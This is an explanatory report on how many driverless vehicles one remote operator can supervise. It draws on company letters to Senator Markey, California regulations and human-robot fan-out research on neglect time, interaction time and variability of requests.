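# How Many Automated Vehicles One Operator Can Supervise: Interaction Time, Neglect Time and Correlated Failures

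## What remote operators of automated vehicles do

Driverless taxis and trucks run on software that steers, brakes and picks a path. The software handles most situations on the road. For the rest, the companies employ people in operations centres, some on another continent from the vehicles, who answer queries from the software or, more rarely, drive a vehicle remotely. One person can serve several vehicles because each vehicle needs no help most of the time.

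Suppose one operator supervises ten driverless taxis. One taxi stops at a road closure that is missing from its map and sends a request for human help. While the operator studies the camera images, a second taxi sends a request from a junction where a police officer is waving traffic through against the lights. The operator can deal with only one vehicle at a time, so the second taxi waits. Whether the wait does harm depends on where that taxi is standing and how long the road closure takes to sort out. Ten taxis may be a light load if such overlaps are rare and brief, but may be too many if a storm sets off six requests in the same minute. The number of vehicles one operator can manage safely therefore depends on when requests arrive as well as on the total help needed in a day, because requests that arrive together cause longer waits than the same requests spread out.

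### Drivers, assistants and fleet managers

A remote driver steers and brakes a vehicle from a distance. A remote assistant responds to a vehicle's requests for information or suggests an action while the vehicle's software keeps driving. A fleet manager decides how many vehicles are in service, which districts they operate in, and how many assistants are on shift.

Most of the remote work that American companies describe is assistance. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the job at Aurora, a driverless-truck company, to that of a dispatch desk advising human truckers. The specialist gives information, and the truck acts on it only if the software finds a safe way to do so. The document is one of seven letters that companies sent to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts in February and March 2026. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox also told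 him that their remote staff do not drive. Of the seven companies, only Tesla, which runs a robotaxi service in Austin, lets remote operators drive. They may take direct control as a last resort, once the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a vehicle has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, until it is out of the lane. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training.

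An operator's role affects how many vehicles they can supervise. A remote driver has to give one vehicle undivided attention throughout the drive, while a remote assistant gives a piece of advice and is free again. Remote driving is also much more sensitive to network delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his inquiry, cites research suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that no research or federal standard gives a comparable limit for remote assistance. Waymo puts its median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. Both delays are much shorter than the seconds a person needs to look at a scene and answer. The time an assistant takes to read the scene and decide therefore probably limits the number of vehicles far more than the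 network does, at least while the network works.

Zoox gives the best example of a fleet manager's decisions, though it doesn't use that title. In its letter, Zoox describes staff who track in real time how busy the assistants are and respond to a heavy load by putting fewer robotaxis in service, calling in more assistants or moving sessions to another centre. Unlike an assistant, who can only work through the requests that arrive, a fleet manager can change how many there are.

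### Watching vehicles and answering requests

An operator who monitors vehicles continuously has to notice trouble, which means dividing attention among all of them even when none needs help, while an operator who only answers requests can ignore a vehicle until it sends one. Waymo's agents answer requests. Markey had compared remote assistants to aircraft dispatchers, and Waymo rejected the comparison in its letter, saying that dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish, whereas its agents do not watch any vehicle or group of vehicles. Tesla's operators watch a queue of help requests and cannot connect to a vehicle at will. Zoox says it monitors its fleet, but its assistants play no part in a vehicle's decisions until a request arrives.

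Answering requests lets one person serve many more vehicles, but it relies on the software to detect when a vehicle needs help. If the software misreads a scene with high confidence, the vehicle may send no request, and no assistant will be watching to catch the error.

Companies can also divide requests among operators in different ways. Suppose two operators are each assigned ten vehicles, and two of the first operator's vehicles send requests at the same time. One vehicle has to wait even though the second operator is idle. Neither vehicle would wait if both operators took requests from a shared queue. A group that works from a shared queue is called a pool. Waymo uses a pool, so an agent who has finished with one vehicle takes the next request from anywhere in the fleet. However, the agent knows nothing about that vehicle beforehand and has to work out its surroundings after taking the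 request.

Waymo also divides its pool of agents by the types of request they can handle. It matches each request with an available agent certified for that type, and it reserves collisions, dealings with police and arranging towing for the Event Response Team, a senior group in the United States. An idle agent therefore cannot help a vehicle if the agent lacks the certificate its request requires.

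### The course of a request

Motional, whose assistants work in Las Vegas, gives the clearest account of a single request in its letter. A robotaxi drives into a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls. The software detects that the situation is ambiguous, brings the vehicle to a safe stop and sends a request with information about the scene and a proposed plan. An assistant reviews the scene through the exterior cameras and sensors and either approves the plan or suggests another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get round the blockage using the outer lane. The software then checks the suggestion against current sensor data. The vehicle stays where it is if there is an object in the path and otherwise resumes its journey. When the assistant cannot solve the problem remotely, Motional may send field staff to the vehicle.

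For many of its requests, Waymo's software keeps driving while it waits for a reply. It sends these requests when more context might help, even if the vehicle could confidently continue without it. According to Waymo's letter, in the vast majority of cases the software resolves the question before an agent replies. The average time from a request to the delivery of advice is "a matter of seconds", including transmission and the agent's review.

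These details make workload hard to judge from outside. A count of requests would overstate the work, since many lapse unanswered. The average answering time probably understates how long the hard requests take, because Waymo's requests range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Long requests matter most when an operator has two vehicles waiting, but Waymo gave no worst-case time for the whole exchange, although Markey had asked for worst-case times as well as averages.

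Remote assistants' answers must be correct as well as fast. All seven companies told Markey that their software would disregard dangerous advice. His office countered with a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Nothing in the office's account of the finding suggests that the assistant was rushed, but the incident shows that the software will not catch every mistake. A company therefore cannot safely raise the number of vehicles per person by having its staff answer faster and less carefully.

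### What a vehicle does while it waits

While waiting for an answer, a vehicle may keep driving, as Waymo's often do, or stand still, as in Motional's example. If no answer comes or the connection fails, the companies rely on the vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop meant to keep the risk of a crash low when the vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip. Zoox gives the example of an automatic pullover. Waymo says its vehicles can keep driving after losing contact until they find a suitable place to pull over. Interiano explains that under Aurora's safety requirements, a truck should make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if an assistant fails to respond for any reason.

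If Aurora's requirement held for every vehicle in every place, a late answer would cause delays and block traffic but would not endanger anyone, and one person could supervise a great many vehicles. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey doubts this premise because a vehicle may need advice to get off the road. California's record gives the doubt some support. In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority complained to the state regulator about automated vehicles that had stopped in travel lanes, some for minutes and others for hours, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

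California's April 2026 rules define a "vehicle immobilization", the worst of these stops, as one in which a driverless vehicle stops in an active travel lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, whether on the spot or remotely. Companies must report how many minutes each one lasted, whether the vehicle blocked emergency responders or stood on rail tracks, and whether several vehicles of the same make were stuck at once. They must also describe how their software reaches a minimal risk condition.

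A vehicle's tolerable wait is the longest delay before it causes danger or unacceptable obstruction. This depends heavily on where the vehicle has stopped, and may be half an hour on a wide shoulder but seconds on rail tracks. Remote staff may also have to meet deadlines set by regulators. Under the rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, companies must respond within 30 seconds to calls from first responders, which are likely to come when vehicles are already in trouble.

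### Staffing in 2026

Waymo is the only one of the seven companies whose letter allows a rough ratio. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a company post of 17 February, reports that about 70 remote assistance agents, including the Event Response Team, are on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent. In its letter to Markey of the same date, Waymo gives the same 70 agents and "over 3,000" vehicles, but declines to disclose operator-to-vehicle ratios on grounds of confidentiality. The figure of 43 is therefore calculated from public numbers, and Waymo's actual staffing rule may be quite different.

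The fleet has since grown to roughly 4,000 vehicles in October 2026, with a target of 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a report by the news outlet Semafor that relied on unnamed sources and is cited in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). The October figure has no matching count of agents, and February's count of 70 is eight months too old to give a reliable ratio. At February's ratio, 20,000 vehicles would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer agents per vehicle over time because its software now sends fewer requests per mile than it used to.

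Some legislators want to fix the ratio by law. One version of a California bill, SB 1246, required one remote assistant or remote driver for every five passenger vehicles, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. For 3,000 vehicles that means 600 people, more than eight times Waymo's 70. An earlier version required one for every three. In its testimony, *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, objected that the bill treated drivers and assistants alike and ignored measured performance, such as how often vehicles request help. The objection seems right, because a ratio that suits remote drivers would leave most assistants idle on an ordinary day. But those measurements are not public. None of the seven companies told Markey how often its remote staff step in, as Axios reported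 in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Waymo's 70 agents can give each of its 3,000 vehicles at most 84 seconds of attention per hour, too little for people to be secretly driving the cars. The number of moving vehicles per agent is harder to determine. The fleet covers about four million miles a week, or about 190 miles per vehicle per day. At an assumed average of 15 mph, that is under 13 hours of driving, so only about half the fleet is moving at a typical moment. That makes about 23 moving vehicles per agent, compared with 43 if the whole fleet is counted. The agents work as a pool, so no individual agent is in charge of 23 or 43 vehicles.

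The ratio of vehicles to agents doesn't show how busy the agents are. In a fleet with 43 vehicles per agent, where each request takes 30 seconds, agents would be busy 36% of the time if each vehicle sent one request an hour, but less than 4% of the time if each sent one every ten hours. Fan-out, the usual estimate of how many vehicles one operator can handle, accounts for the length and frequency of requests, but only as averages.

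In a burst, requests arrive faster than the people on duty can clear them, and the wait depends on the number of requests, the number of agents and the time each request takes. Suppose a power cut puts out traffic lights across a city, and 300 of 3,000 vehicles send requests in the same minute. If all 70 agents are free and hold the right certificates, each has four or five requests to clear. At 30 seconds per request, the last vehicles wait two minutes for an agent. If each request takes five minutes because the scenes are confusing and the usual advice does not apply, they wait twenty. That is too long for a vehicle blocking a fire engine, though one on a wide shoulder can wait.

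## Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Fan-out, the number of robots one person can direct at once, comes from research on small robots. In the early 2000s, computer scientists at Brigham Young University in Utah wanted to estimate it for search robots without testing every possible team size. Their estimate needs only two averages, though both are harder to determine than they seem: how long a robot works without attention, and how long a person then spends on it.

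### The neglect curve

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) starts from a curve that plots a robot's effectiveness against the time since a person last paid attention to it. For a robot heading to a target, effectiveness might be the speed at which it approaches. The longer the person attends to something else, the lower the robot's average speed, because robots run into things they cannot deal with. Neglect time is how long the curve takes to fall to the minimum effectiveness the designer has chosen as acceptable.

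Their example is a robot that accepts a compass direction and drives until it meets a tree or a rock, where it stops and waits. The robot runs at full speed until it stops, so the smooth curve appears only in an average over many runs with obstacles at different distances. Driverless cars probably behave in much the same way, so halfway down the curve, half the cars are still driving normally and the other half have stopped.

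The choice of threshold can change neglect time a great deal. Suppose vehicles need help at random moments, on average after 30 minutes of driving. About 90% of them are still driving without help after three minutes, half after 21 minutes, and 37% after 30. A fleet manager who wants average effectiveness to stay above 90% would set neglect time at three minutes, while one who accepts 50% would set it at 21. The examples below take neglect time to be the average time until a vehicle needs help, which is 30 minutes here.

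Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues measured such curves in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005). Forty students guided simulated robots through mazes, and the software locked them out of each robot for up to a minute while they dealt with a second robot or did arithmetic. After 30 seconds without attention, a robot with a list of waypoints was still working at about 40% of its capacity. Robots that relied on a joystick, or on an instruction for the next junction only, had dropped to zero or close to it. The waypoint robot's neglect time is therefore longer than 30 seconds if the threshold is 30% of capacity, and shorter if it is 50%.

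A lower threshold lengthens neglect time, but Crandall and colleagues point out that it may also lengthen the interaction that follows, because the operator has to bring the robot back from a worse state. A car that gets help as soon as it meets a blocked lane may need only a quick confirmation, while one that waits until traffic has closed in behind it may need several manoeuvres. The choice of threshold therefore determines both neglect time and interaction time.

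### Activity time

In their 2004 paper *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without involving a user. They placed a robot at random, gave it a random goal and timed it until it arrived or got stuck. The results were consistently too high to match what happened when people used the robots. Videotapes showed that users redirected robots heading for a dead end well before the robots stopped. Users also set closer goals than the robots could have managed, because they did not trust the robots to get around small obstacles.

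Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which runs from a user's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Activity time includes any period when the robot is working while its user watches or steers it, and neglect time doesn't. They relate the two by

activity time = O × IT + NT

where IT is interaction time, NT is neglect time and O is the share of the interaction during which the robot is also working. An ordinary car moves almost the whole time its driver is steering, so O is close to 1, and since NT is close to zero, activity time is hardly longer than interaction time. A factory robot does nothing while an engineer sets it up, so O is zero, but it may then run for months.

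In remote assistance, O can span its whole range. It is near 1 for Waymo's vehicles, which often keep driving while an agent considers a request, and zero for the robotaxi in Motional's example, which stands still until the assistant answers.

### Why interaction time is hard to measure

Interaction time is how long one request occupies the operator. Most of that time is spent thinking, which a log of clicks and keystrokes would not record. Olsen and Goodrich divide the work into four parts: choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan as commands. They argue that physical effort rarely dominates even the last part, because the operator has to work out which settings will produce the intended action.

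When requests arrive in a queue, a remote assistant doesn't have to choose which robot to help. However, Olsen and Goodrich warn that a person who didn't select the robot may take longer to understand why it needs help. Waymo's pooled agents don't select the vehicles they help. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that the effort of catching up with each new robot is the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots become. According to Crandall and colleagues, the robot's performance may also keep falling while the operator catches up, so the operator has to return to it some time before its performance reaches the threshold.

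Software can also direct the operator's attention to the wrong place. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a security system that shows the guard whichever camera has picked up the most movement. In a windstorm, the guard sees waving trees. Fleet software that ranks requests by some sign of trouble could fail in the same way if a storm produced that sign in every vehicle.

### From attention demand to fan-out

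Suppose a vehicle drives for 30 minutes on average before it needs help, and each request takes the operator two minutes. The whole cycle lasts 32 minutes, of which the operator spends two on this vehicle. Olsen and Goodrich call the fraction robot attention demand:

robot attention demand = IT / (IT + NT) = 2 / 32 = 6.25%

If one vehicle takes up 6.25% of the operator's time, sixteen take up all of it, and a seventeenth would need time that the operator does not have. Fan-out is the reciprocal of attention demand:

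fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = (30 + 2) / 2 = 16

Crandall and colleagues write the same formula as 1 + NT/IT. The 1 is the first vehicle, and NT/IT is the number of other vehicles the operator can attend to while the first one drives. If it drives for 30 minutes and each interaction takes two minutes, the operator can attend to fifteen others.

Olsen and Wood's version divides activity time by interaction time. Activity time is 32 minutes if the vehicle keeps driving during the interaction, which again gives 16, and 30 minutes if it stands still, which gives 15. The operator supervises 16 vehicles in both cases, but in the second, one is always standing still while the operator deals with it.

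With sixteen vehicles the operator is always busy, and the schedule works only if the requests arrive exactly two minutes apart. The first vehicle needs help at noon, the next at 12:02, and so on until the sixteenth at 12:30. At 12:32 the first needs help again. If one request takes five minutes instead of two, each of the other fifteen vehicles has to wait three minutes.

Whetten, Goodrich and Guo describe another condition in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*. The operator must leave each robot as soon as it reaches a satisfactory level and return as soon as it falls to the minimum, without lingering or getting distracted. They call this a severe limitation, and their simulations suggest that operators may do better with some spare capacity.

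Whetten and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people directed bomb-hunting robots, alone or in pairs. Those working alone kept 3.47 robots going on average, against 2.19 per person in the pairs. The researchers conclude that the lower fan-out did not hurt performance, but the evidence is weak. People in pairs found 3.56 bombs each, while those working alone found five, and with only eight solo operators, the lack of a statistically significant difference proves little. The evidence that working in pairs left people with more spare attention is clearer. In a version of the task that added mines, members of pairs answered 42% more of a simulated commander's questions.

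Because fan-out depends on the ratio of the two times, either doubling neglect time to an hour or halving interaction time to one minute raises it from 16 to 31. Measurement errors affect the calculated fan-out just as much. If a log recorded only the 30 seconds of clicking in a two-minute interaction, the calculated fan-out would be 61.

The formula can also be used to estimate neglect time from a known number of vehicles per operator. Waymo's public figures imply about 43 vehicles per agent. If requests took an average of 30 seconds of an agent's time and vehicles drove 21 minutes between them, agents would have no slack. Agents need slack for busy periods, so the real interval is presumably longer, unless requests are much shorter.

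Researchers can estimate attention demand by giving people a second task and measuring how much time they have left for it. *Plan or not* (2014) reports an urban search-and-rescue experiment in which participants solved puzzles while they worked with a robot. Fan-out was 2.30 when the robot could make its own plans and 1.66 when it could not, so planning helped, but one person could still manage only about two robots. By the formula, the robot took up about 43% of a person's time with planning and 60% without it.

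### Olsen and Wood's robot races

Olsen and Wood tested the formula on simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. A user directed each robot by dragging a small square to its destination. The "simple" robots drove straight towards the square until they hit something. The "bounce" robots could get round small obstacles but became trapped in dead ends, and the "plan" robots could sense a short way ahead and plan a path.

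The researchers could not time interactions directly, so they tested a prediction of the formula instead. All three types of robot had the same controls. If the formula is right and interaction time depends mainly on the controls, activity time divided by fan-out should be the same for all three. They called this quotient interaction effort because they did not want to claim that it was an exact time. To measure fan-out, they gave people more robots than anyone could use and counted how many were moving on average.

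Early sessions went poorly because some of the paid students made no serious effort. Olsen and Wood then held races for groups of eight, with cash prizes for the first three places, and the measured fan-out rose sharply. Each racer had 18 robots and had to find ten targets. Obstacles filled 35% of the maze in the first set of races and 22% in the second.

| Robot | Obstacles | Mean fan-out | Mean activity time | Interaction effort |
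|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bounce | 35% | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Plan | 35% | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Bounce | 22% | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| Plan | 22% | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

Within each set of races, the differences in interaction effort between robot types were not statistically significant, but fan-out varied by a factor of three to five. Clearing some of the obstacles raised the plan robots' fan-out from about five to nine. For road vehicles, this suggests that a ratio measured in quiet suburbs may be a poor guide to the ratio in a crowded city centre.

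In a third set of races, Olsen and Wood made the controls worse by shrinking the display so that users had to scroll around the maze. Interaction effort rose by 46% for the simple robots and by about a quarter for the others. This time the simple robots differed significantly from the other two types. Their fan-out was 1.12, so users were in effect driving one robot at a time, and they spent their effort on giving commands instead of planning. The formula seems to work less well when fan-out is close to one, as it would be in remote driving.

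Dividing activity time by fan-out, as the test does, gives approximately the average time between commands. This is because the average number of active robots must equal the number of commands per unit of time multiplied by the average activity time after each command. The races showed that people issued commands at about the same pace whichever robots they had. They might have slowed down for smarter robots, and the steady pace fits the idea that the controls limited how fast they could work. But the time between commands equals interaction time only if the user is busy throughout, as racers with 18 robots probably were. For a remote assistant who is idle half the time, the same calculation would give an interaction time twice as long as the true one.

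The races also measured people at their best, because nobody in the study worked with the robots for more than two hours and the racers were competing for money. A remote assistant has to keep up a safe pace for a whole shift.

### Slow robots, long instructions and blocked roads

A robot's neglect time increases when it slows down, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Olsen and Wood's fourth set of races varied the robots' speed. Bounce robots had a fan-out of 4.44 at speed 3 and only 1.62 at speed 15. But the fast robots covered about 80% more ground in total, calculated by multiplying the number of active robots by their speed.

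The same thing happens on the road. Suppose the vehicles in the example drive at 20 mph and stop for help once every ten miles. At 10 mph they would run for an hour between requests, and fan-out would rise from 16 to 31. The operator would still clear at most 30 requests an hour, each allowing another ten miles of driving, so the fleet would cover the same 300 miles per hour of the operator's work. The company would have bought fifteen more vehicles to cover the same distance, with slower journeys.

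Olsen and Goodrich's second example is a robot that takes instructions in predicate logic, a formal language for stating facts and rules. It might work alone for a long time, but only after someone had written out a description of its world and what it should do there. If neglect time rose from 30 minutes to 60 and interaction time from two minutes to ten, fan-out would drop from 16 to 7. A remote assistant faces a milder form of this trade-off. Approving a plan the vehicle has proposed may take seconds, while drawing a detailed path through roadworks takes longer but may prevent a second request a hundred metres on. The detailed path raises fan-out only if it increases neglect time by a larger factor than interaction time.

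Olsen and Goodrich also count engineering work as interaction. A robot that runs alone all day still takes a lot of human attention if its programmers have to rework it every night. A robotaxi company's ratio of vehicles to remote assistants leaves out the people who correct maps and software and those who go out to recover vehicles.

Neglect time is hardest to define for a car that stops safely but blocks a road, because it depends on what counts as effective. If effectiveness means avoiding collisions, a car that always stops safely has unlimited neglect time and therefore unlimited fan-out. If it means progress towards the destination, neglect time ends when the car stops. Progress is the more sensible measure for staffing, but it doesn't account for the harm to everyone else. A count of active vehicles drops from 16 to 15 whether the stopped car is on a wide shoulder or in front of a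 fire station. The tolerable wait, which begins when neglect time ends, differs between these two stops, but the fan-out formula doesn't include it.

Progress can also make a robot seem to be doing better than it is. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that is closing fast on its target while heading into a dead end. Similarly, a company that calculates neglect time from its request log will count a misread scene as successful independent driving if the car sent no request.

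### Adding the time spent waiting

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, examine a version of the formula in which Cummings and colleagues had added waiting time, WT:

fan-out = 1 + NT / (IT + WT)

A robot may wait while the operator is busy with another robot, before the operator notices its trouble, or during an interaction. In the example, an average wait of one minute lowers fan-out from 16 to 11, and a wait of three minutes lowers it to 7.

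The correction is in the right direction, but it changes what the formula means. A vehicle in a queue does not occupy the operator, so IT + WT is no longer the operator's time, and the result is better read as a penalty for delay than as a limit on workload. Waiting time also depends on the number of vehicles, so a planner needs a trial or a queue calculation to find the wait with sixteen vehicles in service before judging whether sixteen is too many.

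Crandall and Cummings tested this version and three other methods. In eight-minute sessions, twelve people directed teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots that collected objects from a maze. Any robot still in the maze at the end of a session was lost. The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off, but people with six or eight robots lost more robots than people with two or four. Weighing objects collected against robots lost, Crandall and Cummings put the observed fan-out between four and six.

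No method predicted that range consistently. The basic formula's predictions rose almost in step with the number of robots in the session the researchers measured, and fell between four and six only with data from the six- and eight-robot sessions. The version with waiting time gave much steadier predictions, but they were too low.

The basic formula failed because neglect time changed with team size. People with only two robots intervened unnecessarily, changing routes and goals that the robots could have handled, which shortened neglect time. People with eight robots left them alone for longer and sent them deeper into the maze. Interaction time differed by only 2.34 seconds between the smallest and largest teams. A company that tested remote supervision with two cars per person could likewise underestimate how long the cars can run alone if its staff were free to intervene whenever they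 liked.

The fourth method, which Crandall and colleagues developed in 2005, estimates how well a team performs at each size and picks the best size. It also tended to give answers that were too low. Crandall and Cummings suspected that this was because it relied on averages, so they built a simulation that used the full range of robot behaviour and of the times people took to select a robot. The simulation's predictions matched the observed results reasonably well, but were less accurate for team sizes far from the one that supplied the data.

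### What a robot can do and what its operator expects

If people return to a robot sooner than they need to, out of habit or distrust, measured neglect time reflects both the robot's ability and the person's opinion of it. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates how long a robot can work by itself from how long a person estimates that it can. The robot's ability sets an upper bound on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that bound as the gap between the estimate and the ability grows. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated the fan-out that people achieved.

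A wrong estimate of neglect time reduces the number of vehicles an operator can keep moving. If sixteen vehicles can each drive for 30 minutes but send no requests, the operator has to guess when to check on them. An operator who expects them to need help after 20 minutes, and returns then, shortens the cycle to 22 minutes and can keep up with only 11 vehicles. An operator who expects 45 minutes of driving leaves each vehicle standing for 15 minutes before help comes, so only about ten of the sixteen are moving at any moment.

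*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes a computer game, modelled on an escape room, that was designed to measure both quantities. The player sends robots to fetch keys and open locks before time runs out. While dealing with a robot, the player estimates how long it will work alone. The game then hides the robot's movements and shows a countdown based on that estimate. In the first version, the robots travel in straight lines at a fixed speed, so the researchers can calculate how long each one could work alone and compare that with the player's estimate.

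Later work by the group supports the new model. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed in a new test setting that it was more accurate than two earlier models. Perkins's doctoral dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), reports the same result across three experiments. He concludes that the match between a robot's ability and its operator's attention, not autonomy alone, determines how many robots a person can direct. In the work cited here, no independent group has yet tested the model on real vehicles.

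It is uncertain how far the finding applies to remote assistance. Perkins and colleagues wanted players to set the strategy themselves, and they deliberately avoided a help-desk role in which the person only responds to stuck robots. Most remote assistants have that role. Tesla's and Waymo's staff only answer requests, so they cannot shorten neglect time by intervening needlessly.

For these fleets, the software's estimate is probably the one that matters, since Waymo's vehicles send some requests they don't need to send. If every vehicle in the example sent its request after 20 minutes when it could have driven for 30, and each request still took two minutes, fan-out would drop from 16 to 11, as it does with a distrustful operator. The actual loss depends on how much time agents spend on requests that the software resolves before they reply.

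## Why interaction time is a random variable

The examples so far used the same average length for every request. Real requests range from a quick look at a camera image to a long effort to deal with a blocked road, and the operator cannot know in advance how long the next one will take. Interaction time is therefore a random variable, a quantity that varies from case to case and that people can describe with probabilities but cannot predict.

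A random variable's distribution gives its possible values and the chance of each. For a fair die, each face has one chance in six. The mean is the average over a great many cases. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures how widely the cases spread. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. For interaction time, it is easier to read than the variance because it is in seconds instead of seconds squared.

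Suppose 90% of a fleet's requests are simple confirmations that take 10 seconds each, and the other 10% come from blocked roads and take 160 seconds each.

mean = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 160 = 25 seconds

variance = 0.9 × (10 − 25)² + 0.1 × (160 − 25)² = 2,025

standard deviation = √2,025 = 45 seconds

The mean interaction time in this fleet is 25 seconds, but no request takes close to that. A confirmation takes less than half as long, and a blocked road takes more than six times as long. Blocked roads make up a tenth of the requests but 64% of the total interaction time, so a vehicle that finds the operator busy is more likely to be waiting behind a blocked road than behind a confirmation. If every request took exactly 25 seconds, the mean and the fan-out would be the same, but the standard deviation would be zero.

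The spread also makes the mean hard to measure. A company that timed only 20 requests would have a 12% chance of seeing no blocked roads, in which case it would estimate the mean at 10 seconds. If four of the 20 involved blocked roads, its estimate would be 40 seconds. With a neglect time of 30 minutes, the fan-out formula gives 181 vehicles for a mean of 10 seconds and 46 for 40 seconds, compared with 73 for the true mean. The company would have to time about 1,250 requests to be 95% sure of getting within 10% of the true mean.

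### When requests start and how long they last

When a vehicle fails unpredictably, the operator does not know in advance when the request for help will come, what will have gone wrong, or what other work it will interrupt. The timing of the request depends on neglect time, which is also a random variable, as Nickerson and Skiena (2005) point out in *Attention and Communication*, their analysis of one person operating several semi-autonomous vehicles. The failure and the work it interrupts both affect interaction time.

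The start or the length of an interaction can vary without the other. A confirmation that always takes 10 seconds but may come at any moment has a random start and a fixed length. When a truck reaches the same roadworks at three o'clock every afternoon, the interaction starts at a predictable time, but its length depends on what the road crew has moved since the day before.

The hourly workload varies because both the number of requests and their lengths vary. Suppose a group of vehicles sends an average of 20 requests an hour, at random moments and independently of one another. If requests take 25 seconds on average, they create 500 seconds of work in an average hour. For random, independent requests, the variance of the hourly number equals its mean, 20, so variation in the number contributes 20 × 25² = 12,500 to the variance of the hourly workload. The lengths have a variance of 2,025,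 which contributes another 20 × 2,025 = 40,500, for a total of 53,000.

| What varies | Mean work per hour | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the number of requests (all take 25 seconds) | 500 seconds | 112 seconds |
| Only their length (exactly 20 every hour) | 500 seconds | 201 seconds |
| Both | 500 seconds | 230 seconds |

In this fleet, fixing the number of requests at 20 an hour would lower the standard deviation only from 230 seconds to 201, while making all requests equally long would lower it to 112. A fleet manager who wanted a steadier hourly workload would therefore gain more from dealing with the blocked roads than from evening out the number of requests. This result depends on the mix of requests. In a fleet with only confirmations, the number of requests would be the only source of variation.

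The number of interactions and their length can be linked, although the calculation treats them as independent. *AURA* (2026), a study of shared control between people and software in urban navigation, assumed in one test that each human takeover lasted 0.2, 1, 2 or 3 seconds. There were fewer takeovers when each lasted longer, because trouble that would have triggered another takeover arose while the person was still in control. The same link exists in remote assistance over a longer period. If a vehicle needs a second suggestion a minute after the first, a company can log one long request or two short ones, and its choice changes both the average length and the apparent neglect time.

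Random starts are also hard to reproduce in an experiment. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), drivers in a motorway simulator took over from the automation nine times. The researchers started each takeover request at a random moment between 30 and 60 seconds into automated driving, so that participants could not learn a fixed interval. But after 55 seconds, a participant who had worked out the pattern would know that a request was coming within the next five. A remote assistant can't make that prediction after 55 quiet minutes, so experiments like this one may make people look readier than they would be at work.

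### The parts of one request

The two kinds of request in the example differ by 150 seconds. Splitting a request into seven parts shows where such a difference could come from. The times below, in seconds, are invented. The last column is for a blocked road that the operator knew about before the vehicle reached it.

| Part | What the operator does | Confirmation | Blocked road | Expected blocked road |
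|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Registers the alert | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Switching | Leaves other work and connects to the vehicle | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Understanding | Works out what is around the vehicle and why it needs help | 3 | 50 | 10 |
| Deciding | Chooses what the vehicle should do | 1 | 25 | 5 |
| Acting | Enters an answer, a path or a command | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Checking | Watches whether the vehicle gets through | 1 | 35 | 35 |
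| Resuming | Picks up the interrupted work | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | | 10 | 160 | 90 |

The time spent understanding, deciding, acting and checking probably varies most, because it depends on what has gone wrong. Noticing and switching involve much the same steps whatever the cause, but they take longer when the operator is absorbed in something else.

Most measurements of how fast people respond to an alert come from drivers sitting in the car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found that the mean time to take over from automation ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72 seconds. Urgent situations generally shortened it, and side tasks, especially mentally demanding ones, tended to lengthen it. Individual drivers vary too. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*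 (2026) cites work by Eriksson and Stanton in which non-urgent takeovers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, with a long tail of slow responses. Eriksson and Stanton therefore argued that researchers should publish the whole distribution.

These times are only a loose guide to remote work. An assistant waiting for an alert should notice it sooner than a driver busy with a side task, but the assistant must then connect to the vehicle, while the driver is already in it. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), experts described how the operator receives a notification, checks and confirms it, and only then connects to assess the situation. Tesla's operators must also complete multi-factor authentication with a hardware device to start any remote connection, according to the company's letter to Markey.

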